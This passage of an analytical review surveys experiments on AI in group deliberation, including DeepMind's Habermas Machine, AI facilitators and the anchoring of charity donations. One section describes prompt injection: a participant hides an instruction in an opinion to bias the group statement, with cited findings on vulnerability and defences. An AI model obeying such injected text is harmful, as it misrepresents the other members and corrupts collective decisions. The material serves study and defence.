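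Feedback probably matters too. The players who ignored the label could watch the group's total over ten rounds, whereas people in Bonn made a single decision and saw no results. Without feedback, the Bonn participants may have relied more on their assumptions about AI users. Nobody has tested this directly. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* recommends comparing groups that see only the total with groups that see each member's contribution, which would be a good test.

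Whether the help still works may depend most on the AI's role. People have to decide whether to be generous to an AI partner, but they can use an AI helper's contribution without giving it anything. For example, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a program that adds missing arguments to a discussion, using a list compiled with the help of 66 experts. People could judge these arguments on their merits, and the program broadened the range of arguments even when they knew it was an AI.

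The review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, later published as *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), cites research in which groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. Groups with the tie-cutting bots, which helped players choose their neighbours, did better than groups of people alone, even when players knew about the bots. If this pattern holds, designers who want to be honest should generally build bots that help the players instead of bots that join the game as extra players.

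### Knowing what the AI is for

These experiments mostly test whether people mind that an AI is present. The table shows how much players also knew about its purpose.

| Experiment | What players believed about the AI | What they knew about its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | About half had the truth about their partner | None reported |
| *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* | Some knew the bot was an AI; others thought it was human | Nothing about its strategy |
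| Atella-Suri and Kube | Other people might be consulting one | Not which AI, or what it would advise |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Some opponents were AI, which was false | Whether it acted independently or for a person |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Their partner was an AI, which was true | With chat, whatever it told them about its plans |

Players in these games couldn't reject the AI and keep playing without it, although bargainers could leave an "AI" out of a deal. The AI's goal also wasn't necessarily to benefit the group. S++, for instance, adjusts its play to reach a target payoff for itself, and telling people that their partner is "a bot" doesn't reveal that.

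The chat in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment came closest to disclosing an aim, because the AI could say how it would play and generally did what it said. Koster and colleagues told players either their planner's aim or its method, but had no comparison group that knew neither.

A better test would compare hidden mediators, identified mediators, and identified mediators whose aim is also disclosed. Telling players that the tie-cutting bots were there to help them leave defectors might strengthen the effect, because players would have a reason to cooperate before anyone left them. If cooperation fell only when people learned the aim, the mediator's effect would have depended on their not knowing it, and telling them that the mediator was an AI would not have fixed that.

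### Who stays away

People in the experiments had already agreed to take part, usually for money, whereas public meetings and consultations depend on volunteers. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent Germany's adult population. Each read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, AI would do the work, and in the other three humans would.

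People were less interested in joining the discussion when AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The average drop in interest was small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation. But people objected to AI doing some of the jobs researchers consider most promising for it, including summarising content and combining opinions. They didn't seem to mind it checking facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to that.

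Reluctance also varied widely around the average. People who saw AI as good for society showed little or none, and those who saw it as risky showed more. If the second group doesn't take part, discussions on almost any topic will include too many people who like AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that this divide doesn't follow familiar ones such as education, so an organiser could carefully balance participants by age, gender and schooling and still miss the imbalance.

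The survey asked about imaginary events in one country, and people might become more comfortable with AI after trying it. But most people deciding whether to attend won't have tried it, so their reluctance could matter even if it would fade with experience. An organiser who didn't mention the AI might get more people to attend, but only by hiding something that would have led some of them to stay away.

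## Can an AI write a statement that a divided group will endorse?

The Habermas Machine combines people's opinions, which is one of the jobs that respondents in the German survey didn't want AI to do. Google DeepMind built it to write statements that people who disagree about politics can all endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

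The machine works like a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes terms to all of them. Members never talk to one another. In the main experiments, groups of up to five people worked through three questions in about an hour, following these steps for each question:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
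3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule turns the predicted rankings into a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately criticises the favourite. The machine then writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.
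7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

### A small election

Suppose Dev, Mina and Owen are considering the voting age. Dev wants to lower it to 16. Mina agrees, provided that schools teach more about politics. Owen is against it because he thinks teachers would influence how their pupils vote. The machine writes three drafts:

- A supports votes at 16.
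- B supports votes at 16 in local elections first, along with better teaching about politics.
- C keeps the age at 18 but supports better teaching.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | A | B | C |
| Mina | B | A | C |
| Owen | C | B | A |

If only first choices counted, the drafts would tie with one vote each. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts. Mina and Owen prefer B to A, and Dev and Mina prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons two to one.

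A group's majority preferences among drafts can form a cycle. Suppose seven members prefer A to B by 5–2, B to C by 5–2 and C to A by 4–3. The Schulze method follows chains of wins and ranks each chain by its narrowest win. A's chain to C, through B, consists of two 5–2 wins, while C beats A by only 4–3, so A wins. Because the method compares every pair of drafts at once, nobody can fix the result by choosing the order of the votes, as the facilitator could with the well, the pump and the tank. It also stops very similar drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16.

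Owen now complains that draft B ignores his worry about teachers. A revised draft might add that lessons about politics must be neutral, and all three members might prefer it.

The members have the final vote, but only on drafts that survived the predicted vote. If the second model predicted Owen's preferences wrongly, it may have eliminated a draft he would have liked, and he would never know. The rule also picks the best available draft even if nobody likes any of them much, so the researchers separately asked members how strongly they endorsed each statement.

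### Approval as a training target

The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the predicting model on participants' rankings, which they broke down into pairs. The model learns to give each statement a score, *r*, for a particular member, so that the probability of the member preferring statement *i* to statement *j* is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*))).

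Two statements with equal scores have an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73 per cent chance. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, attributes most of the endorsement the machine receives to this simulated election.

The training therefore rewards approval and, to some extent, how good people think the argument is. It doesn't reward accuracy, and the machine has no way to check facts, so if the members are misinformed, the statement may be wrong too. Approval, like the cooperation rate, resembles the settlement rates that American mediators must not put first. Picking whatever wording people will approve is also plausibly what Klenk calls indifference to reasons.

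Participants had more protection here than in most of the experiments with bots. The researchers told them that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could rank a statement last or criticise it. But they couldn't vote to have no statement, and the researchers had chosen the goal of agreement for them.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and nobody wrote critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

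The machine beat motivated amateurs by a modest margin. A professional mediator might do better, and would normally question the parties before proposing anything. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected ratings. But members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine needed seconds, while people took several minutes, and the researchers consider its speed and potential scale more important than its narrow win.

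A panel of 155 people who hadn't taken part also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They were also less likely to think that the machine's statements expressed the writer's own opinion. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising, so the paper's abstract seems to go too far in calling the machine's statements more "unbiased".

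The critiques helped. In the three main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might favour a revision simply because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. Members ranked the revisions that drew on their critiques higher than those that didn't.

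### Did groups become less divided?

The researchers measured division by asking members, before and after the session, whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", then subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Groups that used the machine gained about eight points on average. One member joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is roughly equal to one person switching in every fifth group. In one of the main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

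Reading other people's opinions was probably not enough to produce this change. In 75 further groups, members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and agreement didn't rise. The difference from the groups that saw statements was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The groups without statements also had no critique stage, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the statements. But groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged about as much without writing critiques. This suggests that seeing a good group statement brings people together, whether a person or an AI writes it.

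People in both conditions sat alone and read text, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would.

### How much the minority counted

About 77 per cent of discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To measure how much the statements reflected the minority's views, the researchers used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence that rejected the position and one that supported it, so that they could place every opinion and statement along it.

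Suppose four members support a proposal and score 1, while one opposes it and scores 0. A statement that gives all five opinions equal weight would score 0.8. If it scores 0.7, the lone opponent has a weight of 0.3. The researchers estimated these weights across many groups and added up the weights of members in the minority.

On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues think the weight rose because the initial statement leaned towards the majority, which gave the minority more to criticise. The example of Owen shows how this could work, and the explanation is plausible, but the weights alone don't prove it. Checking which criticisms led to changes would be a better test.

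The measure is fairly crude. A text's place on the line accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed with the position. The measure also doesn't show whose reasons a statement includes. If the machine toned down the majority's view, the statement would move towards the minority and seem fairer, even if it contained none of the minority's arguments. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that common ground often involves new ideas that aren't a blend of the original opinions.

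Giving the minority more weight in the text didn't stop people from moving towards the majority. The larger side gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the smaller side in 20 to 26 per cent.

### Did the text change people's minds?

Paid online participants may not behave like the public, so the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that assemblies usually hear. They endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and their groups also became less divided.

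Every group considered the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
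| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Tessler said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report of a talk by two of the researchers.

One explanation for the shared shifts is that people who think carefully about these questions tend to reach similar conclusions. Another is that every group used the same machine, which favored the same side each time. To test the second explanation, Tessler and colleagues measured how often a group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its members' opinions, and whether this predicted how many members moved to that side. They found no significant link (p = 0.15).

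This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the estimated link was positive and there were too few groups to rule out a moderate effect. The test also covered only whether a statement leaned for or against the position. A statement that leans neither way can still change minds through the reasons it includes or their order. Groups that considered the same nine questions without the machine would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the assembly had none.

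The members' own reports are just as hard to interpret. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and hadn't changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view. The machine may have put their views better than they had, or it may have changed those views without their noticing. Either way, the extra convergence counts as steering, because it didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. It probably isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because the participants knew who was writing the statements.

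### Agreement without understanding

People can endorse a statement without understanding those who disagree with it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the researchers didn't measure whether group members came to respect or trust one another. The machine might have found a "linguistic compromise" without resolving the underlying conflict. He also worries that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

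In surveys that Tessler and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is only partial evidence, because people aren't always good judges of what they have learned. A more direct test would be to ask each member to explain an opponent's argument and have the opponent mark the answer.

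The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects to agreement as a goal. He argues that DeepMind misread Habermas, who thinks people in a discussion must be open to agreeing but don't have to succeed. He says DeepMind's machine can't let a group conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what sort of agreement the machine produces.

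Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and that members can accept a result as fair without believing all of it. The machine could certainly write such a statement, but it is less clear whether it would do so often enough, because it selects for approval, and approval was measured partly by asking "do you personally agree with this statement?" Adding "we have no common ground" to the ballot would show how many groups feel pushed into agreeing.

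The Habermas Machine uses rankings to choose a statement, which the researchers prefer partly because a member can't gain by exaggerating how strongly she feels. Palomo Hernández also describes its standard of fairness as utilitarian, saying that it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but that describes a 2022 predecessor. His broader complaint, that the machine takes people's preferences as given, still applies to the newer design. He thinks deliberation should give people a chance to argue about what they ought to want.

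His point about the agenda is also well supported. A language model generated most of the questions from 175 examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. But he acknowledges that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

### People who never meet

Sætra imagines people shut in separate pods, making policy through a machine, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. He thinks people learn what matters to one another through the friction of arguing face to face. At the 2025 talk, Tessler himself called the method "minimally deliberative".

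Privacy does let members say what they think without worrying about how the others will react, and it stops anyone from dominating by talking the most. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that the method offers little chance to build trust or empathy, and say it is an open empirical question whether good proposals need either. The answer probably depends on the task. Neighbours who must share a well for 20 years need to get on, while two companies settling the wording of a contract may not.

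An AI can also help people prepare in private for a discussion without replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI prompted people to reflect on a policy before they discussed it live by text in groups of three. Each group had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. Systems that stay active during the discussion raise different problems, because they affect who says what next.

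### Bland wording and bigger groups

A statement with little content may be the easiest to endorse. "We all want a fair voting system" would offend neither Dev nor Owen. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in groups of five, since outside readers found the machine's statements more informative than those by human mediators. But the mediators were amateurs, and nobody asked the readers whether the statements would help anyone make a decision.

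The risk is greater in larger groups, because any specific claim is more likely to offend someone. Tessler and colleagues warn that simply expanding their method could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) suggests that the worry is reasonable, although it involved a different kind of task. AI agents took part as ordinary group members, and under some conditions the groups converged on wording that was more abstract and less informative.

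Minority views may also get lost in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions from people in the United States about tariffs, and another 1,000 about how AI is changing life. Every model represented people who said they held a minority opinion less well than it represented the rest. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order in which a model receives opinions also affects its summary. These summaries involved no simulated election or critiques, so they don't contradict the finding that the Habermas Machine over-weighted minorities. But they suggest that its treatment of minorities in groups of five may not carry over to a public consultation with thousands of contributors.

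The 2026 paper proposes dividing large groups into small ones. For example, a thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make mistakes easier to find.

But small distortions could build up. If each of the three rounds kept 80 per cent of a minority's weight, only about half would remain at the end. If each round instead raised the weight by the same proportion as the critiques did in the experiment, from 0.29 to 0.36, a minority of 29 per cent would end up with more than half the weight. This arithmetic is rough, but it shows why fairness in a group of five doesn't guarantee fairness in a group of a thousand.

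### Members who game the machine

The machine relies on people writing what they really think. But if complaining gets a member more weight, even satisfied members have a reason to complain. Dev could pretend that even draft A is too timid, hoping to move the revised statement closer to his real view. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn such tactics with practice and call for research on how to detect or discourage them.

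A member can also use a prompt injection, which is an instruction to a language model hidden in text that the model will read. Owen might end his opinion by stating that the group has already decided to keep the voting age at 18 and that the statement should reflect this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, 2026) reports tests of such attacks on ordinary language models, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the UK. The models were widely vulnerable, especially when a group was almost evenly split and when the attack sounded like a reasoned instruction. Attacks also worked better when they pushed towards the positions of conservative, unionist parties than towards those of left-wing, pro-independence parties.

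An attack does the most damage when a group is closely split, because a small push can change which side the statement favours. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by screening for injected instructions, putting opinions into a structured form and training the model further. But they warn that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

The Habermas Machine's simulated election might offer some protection. It predicts Dev's ranking from what Dev wrote, so Owen's hidden instruction shouldn't change the prediction to favor draft C. But the drafting model reads everyone's opinions together, and if the instruction influences all 16 drafts, the election will have only bad options. Gudiño tested off-the-shelf models, not this design, so how well the Habermas Machine resists attack is still unknown.

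Honest members can be at a disadvantage too. Language models are often worse at understanding people who write in non-standard English, and a member whose preferences the model predicts wrongly in effect loses part of her vote. The 2026 paper suggests showing members the model's predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes.

### Other rules and other machines

Most of the follow-up work changes the design instead of repeating the original experiment. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) takes questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's dataset and tries to write statements that suit the least satisfied member. For each member, it scores how unlikely a language model would be to write a statement when given that member's opinion. It then looks for the statement that minimizes the highest of these scores. This prevents a majority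 from ignoring a lone dissenter, but it would also reward someone like Dev for pretending to be unhappy. The scores are also only a stand-in for what people would think of the statement.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the Habermas Machine with generative social choice, which produces several statements instead of one, each representing a share of the group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement would represent the 20 people who support it most. Because the statements show the group's disagreements, this approach is better suited to showing a council what residents think than to producing one text they must all sign.

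That difference matters in party politics. Gudiño also built AI agents from the voting records and speeches of Swiss lawmakers and had them work out joint statements through an AI mediator. For some parties, these statements covered more of their members' views than the official press releases did. This was true of nine out of ten proposals for Die Mitte, a centrist party, but only three out of seven for the EVP, a socially conservative one. Gudiño warns that merging minority concerns into one collective statement can hide the disputes that voters need to see.

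*Habermolt* (2026) reduces people's involvement further by having AI representatives deliberate for them. It argues that the Habermas Machine limits how many people will take part because everyone must still read, write and come back for another round. But in the 2024 experiments, members' critiques improved the statements and gave minorities more weight. A representative that misunderstood the person it represents could approve a statement that person would have criticised.

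*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) instead proposes giving members more control over the text. Each clause would come with a list of the opinions that probably shaped it, and the system would check the list by removing an opinion and regenerating the clause. Members could challenge any wording that misrepresented them, and the choice of statement would depend on both how many people approved of it and how much criticism it left out. Zaghouani hasn't tested the design, but it would let Owen find out whether his objection had changed the statement.

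## Does a live AI facilitator improve a discussion or steer its result?

A facilitator works while people are still making up their minds, so it can affect what they say next as well as what they agree on. Parisi and colleagues looked for both effects in their charity experiment, in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. The charities' causes ranged from eye surgery in India to fighting the illegal wildlife trade.

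Each group played three rounds, dividing a budget among three of the charities before and after a five-minute discussion. The researchers told them that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over where the money went.

In the first study, 68 groups tried a different facilitator in each round, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. In the second study, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and tried two styles of facilitator, both built on Gemini. One style summarised and had instructions not to suggest figures, while the other watched for common problems and usually responded with a question.

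People knew when an AI was present, but not which style it followed. They could ignore its messages but could not choose whether it took part. The researchers set agreement as the goal and gave people a reason to pursue it.

### More talk, but no more agreement

The 100-point agreement score compares how much members disagree about each charity with how much all the amounts vary, so people who nearly agree on an even split can score low. Three people who divide the money 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 differ by no more than one percentage point on any charity, yet they score 0. Three who choose 70/20/10, 60/30/10 and 65/20/15 differ by up to ten percentage points and score 97. The score could have hidden some real agreement, but the conditions also differed little on simpler measures, such as how far members' divisions moved towards one another.

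The table gives average results for the second study.

| | No facilitator | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Rise in agreement | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

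Neither style of facilitator raised agreement significantly compared with having no facilitator. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median group without a facilitator finished with a perfect score. Participants all had the same information about the charities and a reason to compromise, so a facilitator might do more for a group with a serious conflict.

People nevertheless preferred having a facilitator when asked to choose their favourite round. Two of the three rounds had one, so even random choices would have favoured facilitators, but those who cared most about the outcome were clearly less likely to choose the round without one. In the first study, people preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, although these two models wrote four to six times as many words as the three people combined. Haiku wrote much less, and its groups talked slightly more. A company that chose its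 facilitator by user ratings could therefore end up with one that writes so much that people say less.

### Feeling included

Many people who preferred a facilitator said it had made the discussion more inclusive. This came up 90 times in comments about the summarising style and 106 times for the questioning style. But people didn't speak more equally, and both facilitators slightly reduced how much people said. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

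That description is only partly fair. Members sent about five messages each even without a facilitator, and the differences between them were already small. Counting messages would also miss cases where someone is better included without saying more, for example when a summary takes up a point that the others had ignored.

On average, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one, so the comments about feeling included seem to reflect the views of those who liked having one. The paper also says that people trusted the process more with a facilitator, but its survey had no question about trust, and satisfaction was the same in all three conditions of the second study.

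### The charity that received less

The facilitators may have changed what groups decided, even though they didn't change how much people agreed. After the discussion, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator than with no facilitator (p < 0.001).

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators turned unusual proposals into anchors, figures that pull later judgements towards them. In one group from the first study, a participant under the pseudonym Bear wanted to give 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to housing for orphans. Another, Alligator, had given the orphans nothing but was happy to change. Gemini repeated Alligator's figures in its summary, including the zero, and asked whether there was any reason to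 give the orphans something. Bear then moved to an even split between the animal charities, Gemini formally proposed it to the group, and everyone accepted.

An option mentioned in passing had become the default, and anyone who wanted to help the orphans had to make the case. But all three people preferred animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result on their own.

A facilitator can also provide the anchor. In another group, GPT-5 mini suggested three ways to divide the money before anyone had given a view. One of them, labelled "urgent need", gave half to aid for Sudan, and a member soon chose it.

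Anchoring plausibly explains only part of the result for the women's charity. Repeating extreme proposals would lower the average only if more of them were low than high. The questioning facilitator also produced the larger fall, although summarising wasn't its main job. A direct test would compare a facilitator that repeats figures with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

### Is the steering real?

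The researchers planned the experiment to measure agreement, and their analysis of individual charities was exploratory. Nine charities and two styles allow 18 comparisons. A strict correction for that many would require p below about 0.003, and this result meets that threshold.

A bigger concern is that the result may rest on fewer independent observations than the number of participants suggests. Each charity came up in about 75 three-person groups per condition, or about 225 people. But after the discussion, most members of a group gave nearly the same answer, so three people provided little more information than one. If the test counted them separately, correcting for this could raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06.

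The results for the two styles also support each other less than they seem to, because the researchers compared both styles with the same comparison groups. If those groups were unusually generous to the women's charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. That share also depends on which two rival charities the software randomly chose for the round. The researchers recorded what people wanted to give before they talked, so comparing how those amounts changed during the discussion would be a better test than comparing only the final amounts.

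The money at stake in this experiment was small. Ignoring the extra weight given to groups in close agreement, the reported shifts cost the charity about $65. It still received $838, slightly more than an equal ninth of the total. Such shifts could matter more on a larger scale, because a thousand copies of the same program could all push in the same direction, while the differing biases of a thousand human facilitators might partly cancel out.

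Groups without a facilitator aren't neutral either. In one of them, Bear wanted to give the women's charity nothing because he found its purpose vague, but after talking with the others he agreed to 20 per cent. They may have persuaded him, or he may have given in because he was outnumbered. In other groups, the first or most confident speaker may have set the figure that the others started from. The experiment can show that a facilitator changed the result, but not that the result without one was fairer.

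The women's charity finding is therefore a good reason to repeat the experiment, but not yet firm evidence that AI facilitators disadvantage particular causes.

### Steering that nobody intended

If the effect is real, it still isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because nobody deliberately concealed anything. People knew that an AI was taking part, and nobody at Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, seems to have wanted to take money from a women's charity. If people mistook the repetition of a figure for a sign that the group supported it, a facilitator that repeats figures to be clear isn't trying to cause that mistake.

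Klenk's account is stricter, because its test is whether the method was chosen without regard to people's reasons. A facilitator instructed to get the group to an exact set of percentages can reach that goal just as well with an anchor as with an argument.

Even if this steering is innocent at first, an operator who learns that its facilitator reliably moves money away from a cause, and still describes it as neutral, is hiding that effect. The groups can't be expected to notice, because each sees only its own discussion and an average shift of five points can't be detected in a single conversation. The charities that lose money take no part in the discussions.

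### Sharing facts without using them

Choosing between charities has no right answer, so it's hard to say whether a facilitator has improved the decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, used a task with a right answer. They recruited 1,475 people and put them in 281 groups of five, with a sixth person as facilitator in some groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event.

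This was a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has only some of the facts and the best option looks inferior until people combine them. If a good fact counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, the full list of ten facts per city gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts that each person received made Myloria look best, with 3 points against 1 or 2 for Eldoron, so a group that voted before sharing their facts would unanimously choose the wrong city.

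Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The facilitators did not know the facts about the cities and had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Participants knew whether their facilitator was a person or GPT-4o.

| Share of groups in which | No help | Reminder | Human | AI |
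|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts shared favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator shared about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, mainly, it seems, because it drew in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. Two-thirds of its messages addressed someone by name, compared with a quarter of the human facilitators' messages. Some people appreciated being prompted, while others felt singled out.

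The AI didn't improve the groups' decisions. Nearly two-thirds of the groups with the AI had shared enough information to see that Eldoron was best, but only 23 per cent chose it, compared with 31 per cent of the groups without the AI. That difference could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the AI made decisions worse. Facts about Myloria, the city everyone initially preferred, were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about Eldoron. This suggests that people kept judging new information in the light of their first impression.

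This AI made participation more equal in one important way, because more groups heard something new from every member. Yet people felt no more able to contribute than those in the other conditions. In the charity experiment, by contrast, some people praised the facilitator for including everyone, although speaking was no more equal. Organisers need to measure both what people contribute and how included they feel.

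### A facilitator that improved decisions

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) also used a hidden profile in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, and got a much better result. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (p = 0.022), both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately.

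The AI, built on GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be settling on one too soon. After each participant's message, the software scored how useful each action would be, from 0 to 100, and intervened only if the highest score was above 70. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator instead wrote every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed it, and people found it more distracting than a human facilitator.

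Better timing may have helped, but the task was also easier in several ways:

- People knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they only had to count. The facilitator's summaries did much of the counting by listing each candidate's exceptional ratings so far.
- Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so the group didn't start out united behind the wrong one.
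- People earned $1.50 extra if they all chose correctly, whereas Alsobay and colleagues paid a flat fee.

Success also depended on agreement, because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading a lone dissenter. The results for the private facilitator fit this explanation. Groups with that facilitator revealed only slightly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without help (1.9 on average, compared with 1.7), yet they did just as well as groups with the shared facilitator, which revealed 2.3.

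The facilitator raised the share of groups that succeeded by 24 percentage points, a much larger effect on decisions than the one on the women's charity. This also counts as steering, though few would object to it. The AI knew the candidates' ratings only from what people said, so it couldn't have been pushing a candidate it already favoured. More importantly, the group's own rule showed which choice was best. Charity donations and most political decisions have no such rule, so nobody can defend a facilitator's influence on them by showing that it led people to the best choice.

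It is harder to defend the AI's instructions not to reveal which kind of intervention it was making. When it argued for a rival candidate, people could have mistaken a routine challenge for its real assessment. The AI could have avoided this by saying "I'm going to argue the other side," though that might have made the challenge less effective.

Private messages are also a problem, because no participant can check what the AI has told the others. People who received them rated the facilitator lower on seven of eight questions, and some wished everyone had seen the same messages.

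### Managing the discussion without rewriting it

A facilitator can do its job without repeating people's proposals. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a video platform at Stanford University that manages the speaking queue and the agenda, and privately encourages quiet people to speak. More than 30,000 people have used it, ideally in groups of 8 to 15. Participants don't have to reach agreement, so there is less reason for the software to push them towards it.

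In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, in person or by ordinary video call, or to meet on this platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. This is reassuring, although the researchers could have missed small differences. The platform also isn't entirely neutral about content, because its private prompts can suggest arguments the group has neglected.

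### Helping people before they talk

Another option is to use AI only before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 people in 391 groups of three discussed one of three American policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might argue. The chatbot was instructed not to persuade them. Others considered the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then talked for ten minutes with no AI present, and the researchers told them so.

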